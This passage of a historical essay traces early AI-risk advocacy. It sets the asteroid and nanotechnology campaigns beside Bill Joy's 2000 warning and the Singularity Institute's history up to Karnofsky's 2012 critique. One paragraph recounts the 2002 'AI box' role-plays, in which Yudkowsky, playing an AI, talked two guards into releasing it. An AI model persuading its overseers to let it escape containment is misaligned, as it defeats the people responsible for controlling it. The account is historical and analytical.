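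In 2002 Chapman, the astrophysicist Piet Hut and the former astronauts Rusty Schweickart and Ed Lu founded the B612 Foundation to get somebody to test deflection by changing the orbit of a real asteroid by 2015. The foundation later planned a search satellite called Sentinel but cancelled it for lack of funds (*How to Stop a Killer Asteroid*, The MIT Press Reader). NASA carried out the first deflection in 2022, 42 years after the Alvarez paper, when its DART spacecraft hit a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one. The political scientist Daniel Deudney (2023) thinks the mission could mark a turning point for the survival of the species.

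### The alliance with weapons scientists

The second workshop that Congress had asked for met in January 1992 at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Participants reviewed ways to track, deflect or destroy an approaching object, according to the official *Near-earth object interception workshop summary* (1992). Many of them had worked on weapons or on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme, and the dissolution of the Soviet Union a few weeks earlier had given them reason to look for a new threat.

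Morrison (2003) describes the meeting from notes he wrote with Chapman. It opened with a report by Lowell Wood, a weapons physicist and protégé of Edward Teller, who had led work on the hydrogen bomb. Wood claimed that asteroids as small as 4 metres across reached the ground about once a year and killed hundreds of people a year on average, although nobody had noticed any such deaths. Morrison and Shoemaker told the meeting that objects of that size do not get through the atmosphere, and nobody asked a question. The weapons scientists then gave many talks about how to shoot down 4-metre asteroids at the last moment. Some astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that these asteroids were about the size of an intercontinental missile. Teller suggested a bomb a million times more powerful than any yet built to deal with larger asteroids.

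This is a clear example of Kingdon's idea of solutions in search of a problem, and the weapons scientists were an instrument constituency in Mukherjee and Howlett's sense.

Felicity Mellor, a British scholar of science communication, thinks the astronomers shared the blame. In *Colliding Worlds* (Mellor 2007) she argues that they presented the threat as a familiar story in which technology saves the world from destruction, and that such a story needs a weapon at the end. This story drew them into repeated meetings with the missile-defence scientists, and their research helped make weapons in space look legitimate. Sagan made the more practical objection that anyone able to push an asteroid off a collision course could also push one onto it.

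The record partly supports Mellor. Astronomers and weapons scientists kept meeting, at Tucson and in Sicily in 1993 and at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in May 1995, where Nuckolls (1995) prepared *Proceedings of the Planetary Defense Workshop*. After the Los Alamos meeting, Time's *Look Out* reported general agreement that the way to stop an asteroid was a rocket with a warhead. But the astronomers also influenced Teller. Within a few months he had accepted that small asteroids were not a problem, and by early 1993 he had apparently come to support a ground-based survey.

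In Sicily, Teller wanted the participants to endorse nuclear experiments on real asteroids. The astronomers refused, as did Pete Worden, the Air Force colonel who had organized the meeting. After a long argument, they agreed on a statement that "many of us" thought construction and testing could wait until there was a specific threat. According to Morrison, "many" meant nearly everyone except Teller. Morrison took part in the argument, so his account probably favors his own side, but the wording of the compromise supports it.

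The astronomers' powerful allies made their own arguments, which the astronomers could not control. In *Military Perspectives on the Near-Earth Object (NEO) Threat*, a speech he gave after becoming a general, Worden asked his audience to imagine an asteroid exploding in the air over Delhi or Islamabad. India or Pakistan might mistake it for a nuclear attack and start a war. Worden thought that possibility alone should have made the world take notice, but it had nothing to do with the kilometre-wide objects that Spaceguard had set out to find.

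### How the cases compare

The table sets the two campaigns beside the position of AI risk around 2000.

| | Asteroid impacts | Molecular nanotechnology | AI risk around 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable hazard | Yes, from craters, orbits and telescope counts | No, since nobody had built an assembler | No, since no machine came close to general human ability |
| Past instances | The dinosaurs' extinction; the 1908 explosion over Tunguska, Siberia | None (living things copy themselves, but slowly and in competition) | None |
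| Focusing event | Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9, July 1994 | None; publicity came from books and magazines | None; IBM's chess computer beat the world champion in 1997 but harmed nobody |
| Available remedy | A cheap survey, then deflection | Guidelines for machines that did not exist | None that a computer scientist could have tested |

On all four points, the advocates of AI risk started from much the same position as Drexler. The lack of measurement probably hurt them most. Astronomers found the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and first gave it a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026, *Enabling planetary defense*). They withdrew the warning after more observations. People who disagree about an asteroid's risk can wait for a more precise estimate of its orbit. In 2000, no observation anyone could have made would have changed estimates of the danger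 from superintelligence in the same way.

Having a remedy also helped the campaign. The astronomer Mark Bailey told Times Higher Education, in *Collision course to extinction*, that the impact risk was unusual because people could predict an impact years or decades ahead and prevent it. Morrison makes the same case for the survey, since there would be little point in looking for asteroids that nobody could deflect. Kingdon would expect officials to prefer a problem of this kind. It also suited astronomers, who could search for asteroids with methods they already used and publish the results.

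But the astronomers had other advantages that the table leaves out. Shoemaker was one of the most respected planetary scientists alive, Morrison worked for the agency he was trying to persuade, and Luis Alvarez had a Nobel Prize. Frickel and Gross would attribute much of the campaign's success to such people. The campaign with better evidence also had better-placed advocates, so we cannot tell from these two cases which advantage mattered more.

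The asteroid campaign had a measured hazard, a spectacular event on live television and eminent advocates, yet it took 18 years from the Alvarez paper to win an official goal and a few million dollars a year. By that standard, if AI risk was still a marginal subject in 2010, that alone would not show that its advocates were doing badly.

Drexler's campaign is a less certain guide, because no one has built an assembler. If chemists had built a crude one in 2005, they might now regard the Foresight guidelines as prescient, whatever anyone had thought of Drexler's manners. AI researchers did build much more capable machines, so Drexler's experience does not show what would have happened to AI risk advocates if progress in AI had stalled.

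### What passed from Foresight to the advocates of AI risk

The documented links between the campaigns all involve the Foresight Institute. In May 2000 Yudkowsky released a new version of the design document *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which was "rushed out in time for the Foresight Gathering", according to a passage quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He co-founded the Singularity Institute ten weeks later. The timing shows that he thought it worth hurrying to reach Foresight's supporters, but not that the gathering led to the institute's founding.

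Bostrom also presented his paper on existential risks there, to a small discussion group at the April 2001 gathering in Palo Alto. He afterwards posted a longer version on Foresight's website and asked for comments. In the accompanying note, now headed *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he asked whether the paper might develop into a white paper for Foresight, Drexler's institute, and pointed out that he had given particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. The paper, one of the founding documents of the study of existential risk, came out the following year in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a transhumanist publication.

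The new advocates' contacts with Foresight lasted. Peterson later joined the Singularity Institute's board of advisers, as did Neil Jacobstein, who had helped write Foresight's guidelines and chaired an affiliated research organization. Drexler eventually moved to the Future of Humanity Institute, where he wrote about AI. Foresight thus gave the advocates some comments, an audience and, in time, a few colleagues. The audience was valuable to people without university posts in computer science because it was technically educated and did not dismiss them.

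The Foresight audience was also narrow. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) treats cryonics, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence as three projects of the same transhumanist movement, although she finds that their supporters had different and partly conflicting ideas of how the future would come about. People at a Foresight gathering had already accepted one technological prediction that most experts rejected, so Yudkowsky and Bostrom could learn little from winning them over about how computer scientists would react.

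Other similarities may not be the result of borrowing. The Singularity Institute published guidelines on Friendly AI in June 2001, a year after Foresight's on nanotechnology, and both were voluntary rules for machines that did not exist. Yudkowsky almost certainly knew the earlier document, but the shared format is not enough to show that he copied it. The intelligence explosion resembles gray goo in that both start with a machine that makes more or better machines, but the idea cannot have come from Drexler, because Good published it 21 years before *Engines of Creation*.

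The astronomers' influence is even harder to find. Chapman and Morrison, like the later writers on AI risk, asked people to care about a small chance of an enormous loss, but this reasoning need not have come from the astronomers, since insurers and nuclear engineers had used it for decades. There is no sign that anyone from Spaceguard advised either of the new institutes in their first years. The clearest connection came in 2008, when Bostrom and Ćirković included Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* along with a chapter on comets and asteroids, a danger that NASA was already paying astronomers to measure.

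## Warnings around 2000 that no organization followed up

The asteroid survey owed a good deal to famous scientists, whereas hardly anyone in computer science had heard of Yudkowsky or Bostrom in 2000. Between 1999 and 2003, several famous people also warned large audiences that intelligent machines might displace or destroy humanity, but none of them founded an organization to pursue the matter in those years. The best known was Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, whose essay appeared in *Wired* a few months before the Singularity Institute opened.

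### Joy's argument

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traces his worry to a conversation in a hotel bar in autumn 1998. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle replied that robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought of such ideas as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book. Joy read a passage there warning that people might come to depend so heavily on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. He found on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

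Joy had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine himself. He had expected the steady improvement of computer chips to end around 2010, but in 1999 a physicist told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy now thought the improvement could continue for another thirty years, which would make the computers of 2030 a million times as powerful as the personal computers on sale in 2000. He believed that would be enough to build a robot as intelligent as a human.

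Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because he thought all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying microbe or tiny machine can keep spreading after its maker loses control of it. He added that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas the new technologies required little besides knowledge, and companies were developing them for profit. A small group, or one person, might soon be able to do damage that had once taken a state. He gave no probability of his own and had no calculation comparable to Chapman and Morrison's for asteroids, but he quoted the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more.

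Of the three technologies, Joy's argument about self-replication is strongest for genetic engineering, because germs already copy themselves. A robot that copied itself would need mines, power stations and chip factories, or some substitute for them. Joy did not address this need when he wrote that it was "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species. He relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec for what would happen next. Moravec thought that in a completely free market robots would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Joy said little about the goals an intelligent machine would have, the question that most concerned Yudkowsky.

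Joy rejected two ways out. Colonizing space would leave most people behind, and the colonists might take the danger with them. Drexler had suggested a defensive shield of nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the living world, but Joy pointed out that it might attack what it was supposed to protect. The only alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and the research that leads to them. As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which preceded the 1972 treaty banning them. He admitted that commercial technologies would be much harder to police, and called for inspections on an unprecedented scale, a code of conduct for scientists, and a willingness to blow the whistle.

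The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*, a press article that a reader posted to the Extropians' email list, Paul Warnke, a former head of the American arms control agency, called arms control an unnatural act because it requires countries to tear down what they have built. The article replied that Joy wanted people to stop before they had built anything. That might be easier in one way, but it also means asking them to give up benefits because of a danger that nobody has yet seen.

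### The reception

Newspapers covered the essay before most readers could buy the magazine. Markoff (2000) wrote in the *New York Times* that such warnings usually came from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, whereas Joy had written an early version of the Unix operating system and helped found one of the industry's leading companies. Garreau (2000) reported in the *Washington Post* article *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* that Joy meant his warning to recall Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Some of the coverage was more about the Unabomber than about technology, as The Register complained in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000).

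Einstein's letter had made specific requests, including a supply of uranium and money for experiments. But when Garreau asked Joy how he personally would stop the process, Joy said that Sun had always tried to innovate ethically, then added, "We are tool builders. I'm trailing off here."

Joy then received invitations to speak. Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, mentions a CNN interview and several Aspen Institute forums. Early in 2001 Joy spoke at Grace Cathedral in San Francisco, where a geneticist, a robotics researcher, a biochemist, a philosopher and an ethicist responded to him. *Re: Bill Joy again*, an account that circulated online, reports that not all of them accepted his argument.

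The most thoughtful reply came from John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of tunnel vision. In the 1950s, they wrote, enthusiasts had expected a small nuclear plant in every home and pessimists had expected apocalypse. Both had overlooked the protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours that later greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Consumers were already doing the same to genetically modified crops. They also thought futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial.

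They were blunter about robots. They said that machines could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old. This was a reasonable description of the machines of 2000, but AI then made most of its progress in machine learning. Their social argument has held up better. It also gives Joy a useful role, as one of the people whose alarms help society avoid what they predict. But they complained that he, like Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells, had thought little about how anyone should respond.

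In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment. He noted that the warnings were not entirely new and had attracted attention because of who was giving them. Others dismissed the warnings. Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, because change frightens them.

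### What Joy did next

Joy kept pursuing the subject after his essay appeared. He soon offered a short list of remedies in the *Washington Post*, which he later wished more people had noticed. At a conference in Camden, Maine, he proposed that scientists take an oath like doctors' Hippocratic oath, though The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* pointed out that a group in London had already drafted one. He signed a book contract and moved into a New York hotel room full of volumes about plague and nuclear terrorism. He was in the city on 11 September 2001. In September 2003, a week after leaving Sun, he was still discussing the essay on WBUR radio, in *The Future of Technology* (2003).

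Joy abandoned the book, but it took him several years. When Reiss (2003) asked about it in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, he said he had written two manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought the attacks of 2001 had made unnecessary. The second proposed remedies that did not satisfy him, so he was "holding off". In February 2006, he told the TED conference that he had given up the book and no longer talked about the subject (Joy 2006, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*).

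In Kingdon's terms, a policy window opened when Joy had no proposal ready. After the September 11 attacks, and the anthrax letters that followed within weeks, Congress greatly increased spending on defence against biological weapons. Joy had been warning about small groups with the power to cause mass destruction, and officials suddenly wanted to hear about it. But he had deliberately left a set of solutions out of his essay, which now counted against him. He told Reiss that including them would have made the essay less striking.

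Joy continued to warn about dangerous technology after he became a venture capitalist. According to Edge's *Bill Joy*, he had co-founded an investment firm in 1999, before the essay, and he became a partner at the much larger Kleiner Perkins in January 2005. That October, scientists published the full genome of the influenza virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Joy and Kurzweil, who had disagreed about relinquishment, wrote together in the *New York Times* that publishing it was very dangerous. Joy told the TED audience that the article worried his partners, who looked into how well the world had prepared for a pandemic. Within months the firm had raised $200 million to address about ten gaps, including the need for better surveillance, faster diagnostic tests and new antiviral drugs.

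Joy could turn a warning into money and work when he had a list of things for people to make, but he never had such a list for robots. He did not think the fund solved the larger problem. In *How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006), an interview from that June, he was still calling for limits on access to dangerous information. By 2011 he was discussing small wind turbines (Fortune, *Bill Joy better batteries key to green power adoption*). When the journalist Steven Levy later asked him about the threat from AI, Joy said that he did not know how to slow it down and was "better at inventing stuff than lobbying" (Afflictor, *Bill Joy*).

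### The other prominent voices

Moravec and Kurzweil, who had supplied Joy with much of his material, mostly welcomed the future that alarmed him. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec, a founder of robotics research at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that machines would overtake people by the middle of the twenty-first century. He regarded them as humanity's children and natural heirs. In 2003 he co-founded a company that makes self-steering vehicles for warehouses. Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2029 and people to merge with them. He continued to make this case, at greater length, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but he was promoting the technology and treated its dangers as manageable.

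Two British scientists warned that machines could take over, and both recommended connecting people to computers. Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that robots more intelligent than people would take control, and he repeated the theme in interviews and televised lectures. He responded by trying to upgrade himself. In 2002 surgeons connected a hundred electrodes to a nerve in his arm, and he used the signals to move a robotic hand. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the German magazine *Focus* in September 2001 that computers were improving so fast that there was a real danger they would take over the world. He suggested that people keep up by altering their genes and connecting their brains to computers. Within weeks he told another interviewer that he worried more about engineered viruses, and he did not become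 prominent in the debate about AI until 2014.

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who was trying to build artificial brains in Japan and then Belgium, predicted a war later in the century, with billions of deaths, between people who wanted to build godlike machines and people determined to stop them. On balance he sided with the builders. After his Belgian laboratory went bankrupt in 2001, he moved to a university in Utah, and he set out the prediction at length in *The Artilect War* (2005). Because de Garis continued the work himself, a computer scientist who believed his warning would have had trouble knowing what to do about it.

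Martin Rees, the British Astronomer Royal, is a partial exception. In *Our Final Century* (2003) he gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. Only a small part of the book was about intelligent machines. He was more worried about biology, and offered a public bet that an act of terror or an accident with germs would cause a million casualties by 2020. In the next few years he became president of the Royal Society and a member of the House of Lords, and he kept lecturing on threats to civilization. But he did not co-found an organization to work on them until 2012, when he helped start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

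### Standing without persistence

These people differed quite sharply from the founders of the institutes on Kingdon's three qualities. Joy had a strong claim to a hearing and political connections. Walker notes in introducing an interview with him that President Clinton had made him co-chairman of a committee that advised the White House on information technology. Yudkowsky had neither advantage in 2000, but Joy kept up his public campaign for only about three years. Hawking discussed the subject in part of an interview. Warwick, de Garis and Kurzweil were persistent, but they spent their effort on building or promoting the machines.

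Relinquishment was hard to keep pursuing because it offered few next steps. A chemist or programmer whom Joy persuaded could stop working, sign an oath or report a colleague, but none of these would lead to a paper, a grant or a post for a doctoral student. The proposal also conflicted with most scientists' belief in open inquiry, so it failed Kingdon's test of fit with a community's values. Joy did raise questions that somebody could have studied, especially how inspectors might verify a ban without exposing companies' secrets. He had asked the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take up the subject along with its work on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries had discussed nuclear weapons since 1957. An institute with two or three employees might have kept pressing that request.

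Nobody can say whether following up these warnings would have succeeded. Yudkowsky persisted for a decade without persuading many computer scientists, so persistence was not enough.

### Did the warnings soften up the public?

The prominent warnings may have had a slow effect, by making the idea of AI risk familiar to people who later joined the institutes or gave them money. Such softening up takes years, so the lack of immediate results does not count against this possibility.

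There is little evidence that Bill Joy's warning led to organized advocacy on AI risk. A subscriber posted Garreau's article to SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list, on the day it appeared, and one reply, from a software executive called Greg A, recommended his company's technology as the solution. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* later quoted him with approval. These readers were already interested in the subject, and Yudkowsky had been writing about superintelligence since 1996. The physicist Neil Gershenfeld, in a passage that Afflictor reprints, places Joy's essay in a sequence of events leading to Prince Charles's 2003 request that the Royal Society look into nanotechnology and self-replicating systems. Gershenfeld does not show that the essay caused the request, which was about nanotechnology rather than AI.

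Advocates of AI risk did not keep Joy's term "relinquishment", and mentioned it mainly to argue against it. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, and proposed trying to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) gives a chronology of how the idea of superintelligence spread. Its entries between 1993 and 2008 include the two institutes and Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller, but not Joy or Rees. One ecologist's table is weak evidence, especially as both men wrote about many dangers at once, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

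The case is much better for Kurzweil and Rees. Pueyo notes that in 2006 Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, under the auspices of the Singularity Institute, which gave the institute access to an audience Kurzweil had spent years attracting. Rees, then president of the Royal Society, lent his name to Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* by writing its foreword in 2008. His two co-founders at Cambridge were the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype. Yudkowsky's writing had convinced Tallinn of the danger from AI.

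## The Singularity Institute: founding, money and methods, 2000 to 2012

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who later became Sabine Atkins. Some accounts date the founding to 22 July 2000. On the institute's website, as quoted by Timelines Wiki, the founders gave 27 July as the day they incorporated it under Georgia law. The institute's first tax return gives only the month. The 27th is the better date for the legal founding.

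The Singularity Institute listed its main purpose on its tax return as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Joy had asked people that spring to give up the most dangerous technologies, but the institute's three founders meant to build one of them and make it safe.

### When safety became the aim

By June 2001 the institute had published both its guidelines on Friendly AI and *Creating Friendly AI*, so safety was a stated aim well before 2005, when later accounts often say the institute took it up. Those accounts also say the institute set out to speed up AI, which has some basis. On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky sent three mailing lists *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy for bringing about the Singularity as soon as possible, but he declared large parts of it obsolete that September.

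Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of blog posts in 2008. As a teenager he had assumed that a mind far more intelligent than a human's would see what was morally right and act on it, so the best thing anyone could do was build one quickly. In 2000 he began to work out how to give an AI good goals, at first mainly as insurance in case he was mistaken. He gave up the assumption slowly, and for a while he found new reasons for the plan he already had. Timelines Wiki, which cites these posts, places the whole change between 2000 and 2003. Although Yudkowsky wrote the posts years afterwards, they are probably reliable on this point because they are unflattering to him and match documents from the time.

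The institute took much longer to stop trying to build AI. In 2007 it restated its mission as developing "safe, stable, and self-modifying" general AI and made Ben Goertzel, who was already designing such a system, its director of research. The next year it helped start OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source project to build a general AI. Eleven interns worked on OpenCog that summer with money from Google. The mission did not include fostering a community of other researchers until 2010, and even the 2013 version allowed for building a superintelligence "as necessary". Neither change happened in 2005, but the institute moved to California that year, which may be how the date got into the story.

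### Design texts, mailing lists and small donors

For its first four years the institute consisted largely of Yudkowsky's writing and the people who read it online. He published long design documents on its website, without peer review, and revised them as his ideas changed. In July 2001 the institute launched Flare, a programming language intended for AI work, and cancelled it in 2003.

Yudkowsky found readers through email lists. In March 1999 he had started one for singularitarians, people who believe the Singularity is possible and desirable and work to bring it about safely. Its stated purpose was to pool their "time, brains, influence, and money". The second list, SL4, opened in February 2000. It was named for Shock Level Four, from a scale he had devised for how startling people find ideas about the future. He wrote that an idea one level beyond what people are used to makes them enthusiastic,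 while an idea four levels beyond "can get you burned at the stake". SL4 was for people already at the top of the scale, so hardly any of them needed a gradual introduction to such ideas.

Some subscribers to the mailing list argued with Yudkowsky that a dangerous AI would be harmless if its makers kept it on a computer with no outside connection and only talked to it. In March and July 2002 he challenged two of them to a role-play over text chat, in which he played the AI and they played its guard. Both let the AI out, though they had been sure they would not. Nobody published the conversations, so other readers learned only that two people had changed their minds. Carl Shulman, who played the guard in a later round in 2005, was presenting papers for the institute by 2009.

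The institute's early work cost little. It received tax-exempt status in April 2001 and could then ask the public for donations, which at first came from transhumanists and futurists, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of an encyclopedia article. A Canadian branch opened in 2004. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), by Brandon Reinhart, a prospective donor, reviews the institute's tax returns for 2002 to 2009. He found that the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005 and that public donations funded none of them, which suggests that a few private backers were supporting him. At the end of 2004 the institute had about $32,000.

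In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was planning a book about rationality to attract talent. Tyler Emerson, who specialized in management, marketing and fundraising, became executive director in March 2004. His task was to build a larger community with enough resources to develop Friendly AI. A month later Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, became advocacy director. They began within the transhumanist movement, sponsoring the World Transhumanist Association's conferences in 2004 and 2005.

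### California and Peter Thiel

In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, which had many more programmers, some of them wealthy. That December Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations over two months. The sum was three times what the institute had held a year earlier. Thiel joined its board of advisers in February 2006.

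A few large donors provided most of the institute's income from 2006, although Reinhart had expected to find a broad base of small donations. In 2007 Robert Zahra gave $123,000, Brian Cartmell gave $75,000 and Thiel gave $125,000. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer, also became a large donor. He and Edwin Evans matched up to $125,000 in donations over the winter of 2010 to 2011.

The table shows the institute's finances for the first three years for which ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives figures. Programme income is money the institute earned from its activities, mainly its annual conference.

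| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | $756,002 | $664,211 | $1,006,055 |
| Programme income | $158,891 | $282,134 | $295,086 |
| Total revenue | $914,898 | $946,356 | $1,633,946 |
| Expenses | $644,669 | $955,744 | $1,314,099 |
| Salaries | $201,200 | $320,630 | $428,321 |

The salaries suggest a paid staff of only a few people in 2010 and perhaps twice as many in 2012. The 2009 return lists Yudkowsky's pay as $95,000, though he told Reinhart that this included an extra month. Even in 2012, the institute spent less than half of the $3 million a year that NASA had spent on the asteroid survey.

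The institute depended heavily on a handful of donors. Without Thiel and the others, it would probably have closed or gone back to being one man's website. Yudkowsky later admitted that he had not been able to run it himself and that others had not succeeded either. He wrote that it had survived because "the funding was available nonetheless".

### The Singularity Summits

The institute reached its largest audience through the Singularity Summit, the conference it had started with Kurzweil and Thiel. The first was a one-day event at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Kurzweil, Drexler and Bostrom spoke, as did the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who wanted to slow such technologies down. Later Summits usually lasted a weekend and alternated between the Bay Area and New York.

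Admission to the Summit was free for the first two years. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, a large expense for an organization of that size, and in 2008 the institute began to charge for tickets and look for sponsors. By 2010 the event made a profit. Reinhart counted hundreds of thousands of online viewers for the recordings and listed coverage in *Time*, the *Guardian* and *Popular Science*. He thought the Summit made unfamiliar ideas less shocking, so that experts who feared ridicule could work on them more easily. This is close to what Kingdon meant by "softening up".

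The Summit spread interest in the Singularity more effectively than concern about AI risk. Its speakers covered brain science, longer lives and faster computers, and the most famous of them, Kurzweil, was an optimist. The science journalist John Horgan recalls in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 assuming he was a disciple of Kurzweil, and that the conversation went badly. If Horgan could make that mistake after preparing for an interview, many people in the audience probably did too.

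The Summit was more useful as a place to meet people. The founders of DeepMind were introduced to Thiel through the 2010 Summit. The philosopher David Chalmers spoke in 2009 and then published a long analysis of the intelligence explosion in a philosophy journal. A few eminent AI researchers also came, including Peter Norvig of Google and the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 2007. In December 2009, Norvig and Stuart Russell published a new edition of their textbook, the most widely used in the field, which mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI for the first time. Norvig's visit may have contributed to this, but Brooks spoke at the same event and remained a sceptic.

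### Rationality blogs as recruitment

The book on rationality that Yudkowsky had planned in 2003 became a series of blog posts. He thought people dismissed the danger from AI partly because they reasoned badly, and that some would see the danger if he taught them to reason better. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote for it, often daily, about probability, cognitive biases, evolution and AI. These essays, later known as the Sequences, came to more than a million words by the time he finished them in April 2009. In February 2009 he had launched a community site, *Less Wrong*, where readers could post their own essays and vote on each other's. A year later he began publishing a novel-length piece of fan fiction in which Harry Potter has learned the scientific method.

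Yudkowsky's writing mainly took his own time, and its benefits to the institute were unusually easy to trace. In 2009 the institute started a Visiting Fellows programme, which brought young people to California for several weeks at a time, and many of them had first heard of the institute on *Less Wrong*. At least four of its major donors in 2013 had discovered it through his Harry Potter story. Luke Muehlhauser became known on *Less Wrong* for his essays on cognitive science. In the summer of 2011 the institute asked readers to donate towards hiring him, and by November he was its executive director.

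Muehlhauser later recalled that the costs of the fellows programme also included rent for apartments in downtown Berkeley. The fellows wrote papers on arms control, forecasting and machine ethics, and presented several of them at conferences on computing and philosophy in Europe and Asia. One person who knew the programme recalled that the institute gave fellows points, mostly for conference papers and for votes on *Less Wrong*. Other readers of the blog cast those votes, so a fellow could score well without persuading anyone outside it.

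### Who was listening

Kingdon's softening up happens among the specialists in a field. The institute did a great deal of similar talking and writing, but its audience was mostly futurists, programmers and students, with some philosophers and a few wealthy donors.

The clearest success was with programmers and students. Many had no earlier interest in AI risk, and some changed careers because of what they read. Some became staff or donors, and some later became researchers, so winning over twenty-year-olds could eventually change the field. It could not do so in 2005 or 2010, because those people had no say over grants or hiring then.

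Donations are weaker evidence that the institute had persuaded its donors. Thiel never publicly endorsed its specific arguments, and he seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI would be catastrophic by default. Tallinn's support is better evidence. In an interview published by Open Philanthropy (2011), the institute's representatives told GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, that he had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's arguments, and that he became a donor after finding no one.

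There is little record of AI researchers supporting the institute before 2012. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn cited one engineer, Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI. According to Tallinn, Looks told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Goertzel, the institute's former research director, rejected its central claim that a general AI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless somebody had proved it safe. His work there ended in 2010 after three years, and that October he published an essay called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

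The institute had not tried very hard to reach such researchers through their own journals. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, at the end of 2011, Muehlhauser recalled that he had once written up four reasons for doing so. Donors would take the institute more seriously, it would look more credible to everyone else, it would spend less time answering the same questions, and other researchers might understand the problems well enough to help. Only the fourth reason concerned getting researchers to work on the problem, and it matters most for the agenda of a science. But after he arrived in California, Muehlhauser began to think that a large effort to publish in journals was probably a mistake.

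### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, carried out the most careful outside examination of the institute. Donors kept asking GiveWell about the institute, and in a June 2010 blog post GiveWell (2010) told them that the institute was not a strong giving opportunity, though Karnofsky planned to attend that year's Summit and learn more. He interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011 and then corresponded with Tallinn. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined their first telephone call.

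Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published his conclusions in May 2012. He posted them only on *Less Wrong* because he believed that everyone who would be interested would see them there, which says something about how narrow the institute's audience still was. He made three objections to its argument:

- Suppose the institute designed an AI with a Friendly utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes and that the machine tries to maximize. Suppose too that a hundred brilliant people had checked the proof that it was safe. Karnofsky still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because nobody could test the design before switching it on. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where experts go on finding errors in proofs of security after decades of practice.
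- The institute assumed that an advanced AI would be an agent, which chooses actions and carries them out. Most software is a tool. Google Maps scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought a general AI could work in the same way, would be much safer, and could help people test ideas for a safe agent.
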